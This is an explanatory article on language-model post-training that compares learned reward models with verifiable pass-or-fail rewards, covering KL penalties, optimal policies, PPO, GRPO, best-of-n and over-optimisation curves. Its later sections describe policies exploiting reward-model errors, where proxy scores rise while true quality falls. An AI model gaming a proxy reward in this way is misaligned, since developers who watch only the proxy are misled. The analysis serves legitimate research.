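# Learned reward models and verifiable binary rewards in language-model post-training: accuracy, KL divergence and flexibility

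## What are the two kinds of reward, and what does KL divergence measure?

Post-training turns a pretrained language model into a usable one. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, and afterwards the model does little more than continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) prompts Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produces the name George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, answers in two sentences.

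Part of that change comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce good answers. Much of the rest comes from reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward usually comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network called a reward model gives each answer a continuous score. It learns to do this from choices that people, or another AI, have made between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training with either reward changes the model's output probabilities, and KL divergence is the standard measure of how much they differ from those of the starting model.

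### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Developers keep a frozen copy, called the reference model, to measure how far the policy has moved from it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference model is most often the model after supervised fine-tuning on instructions, but it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

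In each round of training, the developers' software draws a batch of prompts, and the policy samples one or more answers to each. The reward model or the checking program scores the answers. An update then changes the policy's parameters to make answers that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable. The next round starts from the updated policy.

The setting is simpler than that of a robot or a game-playing program. The answer doesn't determine the next prompt, and the model receives a single number as the reward for the whole answer, even if it is two thousand tokens long.

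### A score learned from preferences

Some answers can't be checked against an answer key. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives the example of a prompt that asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, where somebody has to judge whether the answer is clear, accurate, complete and helpful. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) found in early experiments that people struggled to give answers consistent numerical scores, while tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. Labellers therefore compare answers, and the reward model has to turn their choices into scores.

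The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88.

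To fit the scores, developers replace a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number, then train the model on pairs of answers in which a labeller chose one and rejected the other. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13 and little changes. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the update pushes the two scores towards the right order. Ziegler and colleagues used a version in which labellers chose from four answers, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options.

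The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself and doesn't show that the answer is right. Developers often rescale the scores after fitting. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, set them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's answers.

The labels are also noisy. When the researchers on that 2019 paper made four-way choices themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of those for one summarisation task. OpenAI's post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), reports that labellers preferred summaries made of sentences copied whole from the source text, so the models learned to copy. The reward model's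 score is therefore a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the developers want, and too much training on it can raise the score while the answers get worse (over-optimisation).

### A label from a check

A prompt might instead ask for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. The model writes out its working and puts the final number in an agreed place. A short program extracts the number and compares it with 77, and the reward is 1 if they match. For code, the check is typically a set of unit tests. Lambert's example is a function for Fibonacci numbers, which must return 0, 1 and 55 for three given inputs. Some developers give partial credit for passing some of the tests, but the reward is usually all or nothing.

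Unlike a preference score, a label of this sort has a fixed meaning, since 1 means "passed" on every prompt. But the program that checks for 77 ignores the working, so a muddled derivation that happens to reach the right number gets the same reward as a clean one.

The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open post-training recipe that kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a "verification function". The roughly 30,000 prompts for this step came from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic problems), MATH (harder competition problems), and instructions with constraints that a program can test. Other groups had already trained models this way, on the correctness of their mathematics. Lambert recalls that the method was first going to be named "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards". The team chose "verifiable" instead because a unit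 test can accept many different correct programs rather than a single true answer.

Training on a "direct reward label" means using the verifier's 1 or 0 as the reward, with no learned preference score in between. This differs from using a network trained to *predict* whether an answer is correct, because the network's output is an estimate that can be wrong, and the policy may learn to exploit the errors.

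The phrase is easy to confuse with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is a preference-based method. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss from above but replaces the reward model's score with β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the policy's probability for answer y, π₀(y) is the reference model's, and β is a constant. The substitution relies on a formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty. In its basic form, DPO uses a fixed collection of pairs and needs no new answers from the policy. It removes the explicit reward model and the reinforcement learning, but it still relies on human or AI preferences and is subject to their noise. The Tülu 3 recipe uses DPO as one stage and RLVR as the next.

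### One objective for both

Whichever reward the developers choose, the textbook objective is the same:

maximise (average reward) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small β lets it move further away to increase reward. Some papers write λ instead of β.

Ziegler and colleagues applied this penalty when training a pretrained language model on human preferences, borrowing it from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on other sequence models. Their policy was the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They gave three reasons for the penalty. It preserves some randomness in the answers, and it keeps the policy within the range of text on which the reward model's scores can be trusted. In their style tasks, labellers judged only whether a passage was, say, cheerful, so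 the penalty was also needed to keep the passage coherent and on topic. Only the second reason concerns the reward model's errors, so it matters much less when a program checks the answer. The other two don't obviously depend on where the reward comes from.

Values of β don't transfer easily between papers. In Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and used β = 0.05 for their final model with 8 billion parameters. Dividing the whole objective by ten shows that this is equivalent to β = 0.005 with a reward of 1. The KL that a run reaches is a better basis for comparison. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, so for some experiments they fixed a target KL and adjusted β automatically until the policy met it.

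### KL divergence on three answers

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions. In a simplified version of the prime-number prompt with only three possible answers, the reference model gets the sum right 60% of the time, and training raises that to 90%.

| Answer | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio | Policy × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77, adding the primes in order | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
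| 77, grouping the primes into round sums | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 78, counting 1 as a prime | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 | −0.14 |

The log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. The KL divergence is the sum of these log-ratios, each weighted by the policy's current probability of giving that answer. Here it is 0.25 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if the two distributions were identical, and it can't be negative. With β = 0.1, the objective has risen from 0.6 to 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.875.

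KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. The calculation above runs from the policy to the reference model, weighting by the policy's probabilities, and the penalty uses this same direction, which many writers call the reverse KL. Weighting by the reference model's probabilities instead (and flipping the ratio) gives 0.33 for the same table. The difference can be far larger. If training removes the answer 78 altogether and leaves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 on the two correct answers, the KL from policy to reference is 0.55 nats. The KL from reference to policy is infinite, because the reference model still gives some probability to an answer that the policy never produces. The penalty for abandoning an answer is therefore limited, but it rises steeply when the policy gives high probability to text that the reference model almost never produces.

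A real prompt has too many possible answers to list, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* calls the exact calculation intractable. Developers instead estimate the KL from samples. The policy generates an answer, and the software sums the log-probabilities of its tokens under the policy, then subtracts the same sum under the reference model. The average difference over many answers converges on the KL. For the toy prompt, a single sample would give 0.56, 0 or −1.39, so the method is noisy, and a small batch can produce a negative estimate even though the KL is never negative.

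A common remedy is an estimator known as K3, after a note by the researcher John Schulman (the plain log-ratio is K1). If ρ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's, K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ. For the three answers, K3 is 0.13, 0 and 1.61. The weighted average is again 0.25, but no value is negative and the spread is smaller. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes the use of K3 in training to these two properties, which both help keep training stable.

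However, training needs the gradient of the penalty, which is the direction in which to change the parameters, and an estimator can get the value right but the gradient wrong. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested this on a tiny model of binary sequences for which the exact gradient has a formula. Of the set-ups compared, only K1 subtracted from the reward gave an unbiased gradient, while K3 showed high bias in every position tested. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) adds that the choice makes a significant difference when the KL is large. A reported KL can therefore be accurate even if the penalty used in training pushed the model in a somewhat different direction than the objective implies.

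Answer length also complicates comparisons of KL figures. The KL of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens, and papers may report either the sum or the average per token. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats on 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token. Over a 2,000-token solution, the same 8 nats would average 0.004 nats per token, a very slight change.

### PPO and GRPO

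This literature mostly uses two algorithms to update the policy. One, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a value model alongside the policy to predict, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the difference between the actual outcome and that prediction, and it determines whether a token becomes more or less likely. PPO also limits the size of each update. Once a token's probability has moved past a set ratio in the desired direction (20% either way in Tülu 3), the incentive to move it further disappears. This limit compares the policy only with the version that generated the current batch, so many small updates can still move it far from the reference model. Only the KL penalty, which PPO users conventionally subtract from the reward, keeps the policy close to the reference model.

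Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), saves memory by removing the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the version for verifiable rewards, in which every reward is 0 or 1. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal.

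GRPO keeps PPO's limit on step size but puts the KL penalty in the loss as a separate term. As a result, the scale of the reward cancels out before the penalty is added, and a reward of 10 for a correct answer has the same effect as a reward of 1. This is another reason not to compare β across algorithms. DeepSeekMath's iterative version also replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each iteration, which resets the measured KL to zero however far the policy has already moved.

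Neither PPO nor GRPO is tied to one kind of reward. DeepSeekMath describes GRPO with a learned reward model, and Lambert and colleagues ran PPO with both a reward model and a verifier. A comparison of the two rewards therefore has to use the same algorithm for both, because a difference in results could otherwise come from the algorithm.

### Accuracy, KL and flexibility

The two kinds of reward can be compared on task accuracy, the share of the policy's answers that are correct, and on the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model. Task accuracy differs from reward-model accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. Ziegler and colleagues plotted reward against KL in 2019, and Lambert and colleagues plotted test scores against KL for RLVR. Both plots show how much a policy gains for each nat of KL divergence.

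The toy prompt shows why accuracy alone is not enough. A second policy could also answer correctly 90% of the time but no longer use the round-sums method, with probabilities of 0.9, 0 and 0.1. A verifier would give both policies the same average reward, but the second policy's KL is 0.59 nats, more than twice that of the policy in the table.

The second policy has lost part of its flexibility. Flexibility here means how much a trained policy keeps of three things the reference model had. The first is variety, the range of different answers it gives to the same prompt. A common test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The second is the model's ability on tasks that the training didn't target. The third is its capacity to learn further in a new round of training, which depends partly on variety because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers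 that all earn the same reward.

KL divergence is related to all three but doesn't measure any of them. It is averaged over a set of prompts, usually those used in training, so it can be small on arithmetic problems even if the model's answers about economics have changed a lot.

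## How much KL divergence does a given gain in reward cost?

In the prime-number example, two policies both answered correctly 90% of the time, one at a KL of 0.25 nats and the other at 0.59. The lowest KL at which any policy can reach 90% is 0.23 nats, achieved by giving the three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These probabilities come from a general formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The formula applies to both kinds of reward, but KL grows differently with each. With a pass-or-fail reward, even perfect accuracy requires only a finite KL, which depends only on how often the reference model already succeeds. A learned score has no comparable stopping point, and training can keep raising it, with each further gain requiring more KL than the last.

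### The optimal policy

Let J(π) be the training objective from the previous section, the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀). As before, π₀(y) is the reference model's probability of answer y, and r(y) is the reward for that answer.

To build the best policy, multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

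Researchers call the result a tilted policy because it favours high-reward answers. A small β makes this preference strong, while a very large β leaves the policy almost identical to the reference model.

The proof is short, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out for any reward with an upper limit. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. (This is the substitution that lets DPO do without a separate reward model.) Putting that expression for the reward back into the objective makes the terms in π₀ cancel:

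J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

Only the last term depends on the policy. It is zero when π equals π\* and otherwise lowers the objective by β times the KL divergence of π from π\*, so π\* is the only optimal policy.

In the prime-number example, the reference model gives the two correct answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and the wrong one 0.4. With β = 0.558, exp(1/β) is 6. Multiplying the correct answers' probabilities by 6 gives weights of 2.4 and 1.2, while the wrong answer's weight stays at 0.4. Dividing by the total of 4 gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The two correct answers keep their original ratio of two to one. Both of the earlier policies changed that ratio, which added 0.03 and 0.36 nats of KL divergence, respectively, without increasing the reward.

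### What a pass-or-fail reward costs

With a reward of 1 or 0, tilting multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. The calculation therefore needs only one fact about the reference model, its success rate p0. If μ is the success rate that the policy should reach, Dymetman gives the β that produces it and the KL that it costs:

1/β = ln(μ/(1−μ)) + ln((1−p0)/p0)

KL = μ ln(μ/p0) + (1−μ) ln((1−μ)/(1−p0))

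The equation for β is simplest in terms of odds. Raising a model's success rate from 10% to 90% changes its odds of success from 1:9 to 9:1. This multiplies the odds by 81, so 1/β is the natural logarithm of 81, or 4.39. The KL divergence required is the same as that between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities μ and p0.

| Reference success rate p0 | β that gives 90% | KL at 90% success (nats) | KL at 100% success (nats) |
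|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.228 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.147 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.110 | 5.89 | 6.91 |

The β required to reach a target success rate depends on the reference model's own success rate, p0. If the target is 90% and the reference model already succeeds 90% of the time, no tilt is needed (an infinite β). Dymetman therefore recommends choosing a target success rate, estimating p0 from a batch of the reference model's answers, and calculating β from the two.

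Developers often use a much smaller β than any in the table. The Tülu 3 setting described earlier is equivalent to β = 0.005 with a reward of 1, for which the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of success by e²⁰⁰. That policy is almost perfect even on a prompt that the reference model gets right once in a million attempts. If such a run stalls at 70% accuracy on its training prompts, the reason is unlikely to be that the KL penalty outweighs the reward from further improvement.

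### The cheapest fully correct policy

The final column of the table is −ln p0, the lowest possible KL for a policy that is always correct. The policy that achieves it is the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to correct answers with their relative probabilities unchanged. To sample from it, one could draw answers from the reference model and discard the wrong ones.

To see why it is the cheapest, take any policy π that never gives a wrong answer. On a correct answer, the reference probability equals p0 times the filtered model's probability. Substituting this into the definition of KL gives

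KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π ‖ filtered model) + ln(1/p0)

The second term is the same for every fully correct policy, and the first term is zero only for the filtered model. In the prime-number example, the filtered model gives the two correct answers probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and its KL divergence is 0.51 nats. A policy that always adds the primes in order is just as accurate, but its KL divergence is 0.92 nats.

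Without a KL penalty, these two policies are tied, since both score 1. With a penalty, the tilted policy approaches the filtered model as β shrinks towards zero. This describes the ideal optimum, and training a real network may produce a quite different policy, with far less variety.

A policy that is only partly correct can also move away from the reference model in ways that don't increase its reward. Its total KL is the sum of the coin-to-coin KL above, the KL among correct answers (weighted by μ), and the KL among wrong answers (weighted by 1−μ). *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same split for the KL from the reference model to the policy. The split can be used to check a training run. On a prompt with p0 = 0.5, accuracy accounts for at most 0.69 nats. If the measured KL is 10 nats, more than 9 of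 them come from changes in which correct or wrong answers the policy gives. Some of these changes, such as clearer working, may be useful even though the verifier doesn't reward them.

The same paper proves that a penalty on the full KL always leaves the optimal policy short of perfect accuracy if the reference model makes any mistakes. As the success rate μ approaches 1, the KL added per unit of success rises without limit, even though the total KL stays finite, so the optimum, where this rate equals 1/β nats, falls below μ = 1. The size of the shortfall depends on the direction of the KL. With p0 = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the usual penalty, from policy to reference, leaves an optimal policy that is wrong about once in 2,450 answers. A penalty in the opposite direction with the same β leaves one that is wrong about 9% of the time.

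### Hard prompts and mixed sets of prompts

The KL divergence needed for full correctness grows without bound as p0 approaches zero, but it grows only logarithmically, with each tenfold drop in p0 adding 2.3 nats. If the reference model solves a prompt once in a million attempts, full correctness requires 13.8 nats, which is only 0.007 nats per token over a 2,000-token solution.

When the reference model has only a small probability p0 of answering a prompt correctly, finding a correct answer is usually a bigger obstacle than the KL divergence needed to make that answer likely. The reference model needs 1/p0 attempts on average to produce its first correct answer. If p0 is 0.001 and GRPO samples eight answers, there is less than a 1% chance that any of them is correct, so the prompt almost never provides a learning signal. If p0 is exactly zero, tilting can't help, because zero multiplied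 by any factor is still zero.

These formulas apply to one prompt at a time, and using an average success rate in them gives the wrong KL divergence. Suppose a training set has two prompts, and the reference model gets one right 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The average is 50%, and the table gives a KL divergence of 0.37 nats for going from 50% to 90%. But the smallest KL divergence that achieves a 90% average across the two prompts comes from raising the easy one to 99.7% and the hard one to 80%. This requires 0.09 nats on the easy prompt and 1.37 on the hard one, or 0.73 per prompt, about twice the figure from the table.

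Using the same β for both prompts produces this split. A small gain in accuracy then requires the same extra KL on either prompt, so moving a little KL from one to the other can't raise average accuracy. The policy can therefore change much more on some prompts than others, with most of the change on the hardest prompts it learned to solve, and a run's average KL doesn't show this.

### What a continuous score costs

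Unlike binary rewards, reward-model scores can take many values. We can idealise the scores of the reference model's answers to a prompt as Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, so that their density is proportional to exp(−(r−m)²/(2σ²)). Tilting multiplies this density by exp(r/β). Completing the square shows that the result is another Gaussian, with the same standard deviation and a mean of m + σ²/β.

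The gain in average score is therefore σ²/β. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal width is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², which here comes to σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β from the two expressions gives

gain = σ × √(2 × KL)

A reward gain of one standard deviation requires a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, a gain of two requires 2 nats, and a gain of three requires 4.5 nats. Doubling the gain quadruples the KL divergence required, but with enough KL divergence the policy can reach any score.

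No other policy can do better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove this in a few lines for Gaussian rewards, using a standard inequality between averages under two distributions. It implies that, for any positive number t,

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

Choosing t = √(2 × KL)/σ minimizes the right-hand side, giving σ√(2 × KL). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the limit also holds, with a suitable constant in place of σ, for any reward whose tails under the reference model are no fatter than a Gaussian's. A better training algorithm can't exceed this limit. The limit can be higher only if the reference model produces very high-scoring answers more often than a Gaussian would. For one class of these fatter tails, Mroueh adds a term proportional to the KL.

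A real model with a limit on answer length has a finite number of possible answers, so their scores have a maximum. Dymetman shows that reaching this maximum requires a KL divergence of at least −ln of the total probability that the reference model gives to the top-scoring answers. With a verifier, these are all the correct answers and may hold half of the probability, but with a learned score there may be only one. If the reference model gives each of that answer's 200 tokens a probability of one half, the required KL divergence is 139 nats. Errors in the reward model are likely to make higher scores misleading long before a policy reaches the maximum.

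For small gains, the two rewards require nearly the same KL divergence, which is approximately the squared gain divided by twice the reward's variance, whatever the shape of its distribution. A pass-or-fail reward has variance p0(1−p0), where p0 is the starting pass rate. Going from 50% to 60% should therefore require about 0.020 nats, and the exact formula gives the same value to three decimal places.

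For larger gains, the KL divergence required also depends on the shape of the reward distribution. Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% requires 0.37 nats, slightly more than the 0.32 given by the Gaussian approximation. Raising it from 10% to 90% requires 1.76 nats, about half the approximation's 3.56. When success is rare, the reward has a long upper tail relative to its variance, so large gains require less KL divergence than the approximation predicts.

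### The Jeffreys identity and the square-root law

A single equation covers both cases. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the optimal policy's gain in reward is

gain = β × [KL(π\* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π\*)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions. The proof starts from the rearranged formula for the reward, r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Averaging this over the optimal policy's answers gives β × KL(π\* ‖ π₀) + β ln Z. Averaging it over the reference model's answers gives −β × KL(π₀ ‖ π\*) + β ln Z. Subtracting the second from the first cancels β ln Z and gives the identity. The proof requires no assumption about how the rewards are distributed.

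The worked examples satisfy the identity. When the success rate rises from 50% to 90%, the KL divergence is 0.368 nats from policy to reference and 0.511 nats from reference to policy. Multiplying their sum, 0.879, by β = 0.455 gives 0.4, the gain in success rate. When the success rate rises from 10% to 90%, both divergences are 1.758 nats, and multiplying their sum by β = 0.228 gives the gain of 0.8. For the Gaussian score, each divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the identity gives a gain of σ²/β, as before.

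The identity is compatible with the belief, based on earlier experiments with learned reward models, that reward gains grow with the square root of KL. It contains β, which has to shrink as the KL budget grows. For a Gaussian score, β equals σ/√(2 × KL), and substituting this into the identity gives the square-root law exactly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore overstate the conflict when they present the result as disproving that belief.

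They are right that the square root is not a universal formula. It is exact for a Gaussian score and a good approximation for small gains with any reward, but it can overestimate or underestimate larger gains. With a pass-or-fail reward, the gain stops once the policy is always correct, while the square root keeps rising. The square root can also be too low. If σ is the reward's own standard deviation, the formula predicts that a budget of 1.76 nats will raise a 10% success rate to 66%, but the best policy within that budget reaches 90%. Mroueh shows that the square root is a guaranteed upper limit if the tails are no fatter than a Gaussian's and a suitable constant replaces σ.

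Computing the two divergences in the identity seems to require the optimal policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the gain as a covariance under the reference model, between the reward and the weight exp(r/β)/Z. A developer can then sample answers from the reference model, score them, and estimate the best possible gain and its KL before training. In their tests, about a thousand answers per prompt were usually enough, though a small β needed more because a few high-scoring answers then account for most of the total weight.

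### How close real methods come

These estimates can be used to measure how far an actual method falls short of the theoretical limit. The methods that Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested include best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. It draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This changes the distribution of answers, so best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence from the reference model, like any other policy.

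With a pass-or-fail reward and ties broken at random, best-of-n achieves its success rate with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original model. It fails only if all n answers are wrong, so its success rate is 1 − (1−p0)ⁿ, where p0 is the original model's success rate. It leaves the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged. A model that succeeds 10% of the time needs 22 samples to reach 90%, with a KL divergence of 1.76 nats.

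Many papers calculate the KL of best-of-n as ln n − (n−1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is only an upper bound and shows that it can be far too high when there are few distinct outcomes. In its example, a model has two equally likely answers, one of them correct. The true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n, while the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000. The formula is much more accurate when every answer is improbable and has its own score, as is common with long answers and a learned reward model. If the scores are Gaussian, the best of 1,000 answers is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The highest average any policy could reach with a KL of 5.91 nats is 3.44 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-n gets 94% of the possible gain.

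Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n, PPO and GRPO with the estimated limit on two tasks, both with learned reward models. The safety task used prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and started from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. The summarisation task used Reddit posts and started from Pythia, a 1-billion-parameter model. They estimated the limit from 10,000 reference answers per prompt and used up to 10,000 samples for best-of-n. They tried 13 configurations each of PPO and GRPO on safety and 15 each on summarisation. The table gives the largest gain in reward-model score within the KL range that the estimated limit covered.

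| Task | KL range (nats) | Theoretical limit | Best-of-n | Best GRPO run | Best PPO run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0–9.14 | 2.764 | 2.722 | 2.117 | 2.084 |
| Summarisation | 0–7.96 | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.214 |

Best-of-n achieved at least 98% of the possible gain on both tasks. GRPO achieved 77% on safety and 73% on summarisation, and PPO achieved 75% and 55%. PPO was also much more sensitive to its settings, with maximum gains on safety ranging from 0.918 to 2.084, compared with 1.886 to 2.117 for GRPO. PPO's 0.214 on summarisation came from a run so noisy that the researchers left it out of their main comparison and plotted one that reached 0.187 instead.

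At the high end of the KL range, the near-perfect result for best-of-n partly reflects how the limit was estimated. Reweighting 10,000 samples can't produce a KL above ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, and at that extreme all the weight falls on the best sample, which is almost the same as best-of-n with n = 10,000. The comparison is more informative at lower KLs, where 10,000 samples are plenty for estimating the limit. Best-of-n stayed on or near the limit there too, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it.

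Best-of-n achieves this efficiency by generating n attempts for every answer, each time someone uses the model. PPO and GRPO train the improvement into the model's parameters, so one attempt is enough, but the same parameters have to serve every prompt. The theoretical limit assumes that the policy can adjust its answers to each prompt independently, so the experiment can't separate the shortfall due to the training algorithms from the shortfall due to the network's limits. The experiment also used only learned scores, so it doesn't show whether PPO and GRPO waste as much KL when the reward comes from a verifier.

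## What happens when training pushes further against a learned reward model?

The gains in the previous section were in the proxy reward, which is the reward model's own score. The gold reward is the measure of what developers actually want. The two usually rise together early in training, but once over-optimisation sets in, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward levels off and often falls.

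### Why the score stops tracking quality

Labellers usually compare answers sampled from the reference model or a similar model. The reward model therefore learns to distinguish between common answers, and extrapolates when it scores rare ones. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common, including some that score highly only because of the reward model's errors.

The tilting formula from the previous section shows how this happens. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives a good answer 30% of the time (gold reward 1), an ordinary one 69.9% of the time (gold reward 0) and a flawed but impressive-looking one 0.1% of the time (gold reward −1). The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the flawed answer a 2. That mistake could easily go unnoticed, because even 600 sampled answers would contain the flawed one less than once on average. The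 table shows the optimal policy for this reward model as the KL coefficient β shrinks.

| β | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Share of flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.8% |
| 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 4.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.38 | 1.32 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 6.76 | 1.99 | −0.97 | 99% |

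Up to a KL divergence of about 0.85 nats, most of the change comes from replacing ordinary answers with good ones. Beyond that, the flawed answer increasingly replaces the others. The proxy reward rises throughout the table, so a developer who watched only that column would not notice the problem.

More comparisons of the same kind don't always fix such errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a prompt with two groups of answers, such as step-by-step solutions and direct replies, where labellers compare answers only within a group. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the score difference within each labelled pair, so adding 5 to every score in one group doesn't change it. A reward model can therefore rank every labelled pair correctly and still score the worse group higher by any margin.

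Purely random error is less harmful. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, a high proxy score reflects partly quality and partly luck, in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average 1 point above average in gold reward. Such noise shrinks the gain but never turns it into a loss, so a falling gold reward suggests a more harmful kind of error.

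### The 2022 over-optimisation curves

Measuring the gold reward with people is expensive because a single curve needs a great many judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised GPT-3-type policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

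They described the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

In the best-of-n formula, the term a × d is the square-root law that holds for a perfect Gaussian reward, and the other term is the damage from the proxy's errors. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. With reinforcement learning, the gain declines more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They acknowledge that the reinforcement-learning formula can't be right for very small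 d, because its slope approaches infinity as d approaches zero.

Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards. In reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every reward-model size and only *b* changed, so gold reward peaked at a higher KL with a larger reward model. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL, though the larger one gained less because it started with a higher gold reward.

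Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve and to over-optimise. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak. A KL of 10 nats can therefore be harmless with one algorithm and well past the peak with another. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

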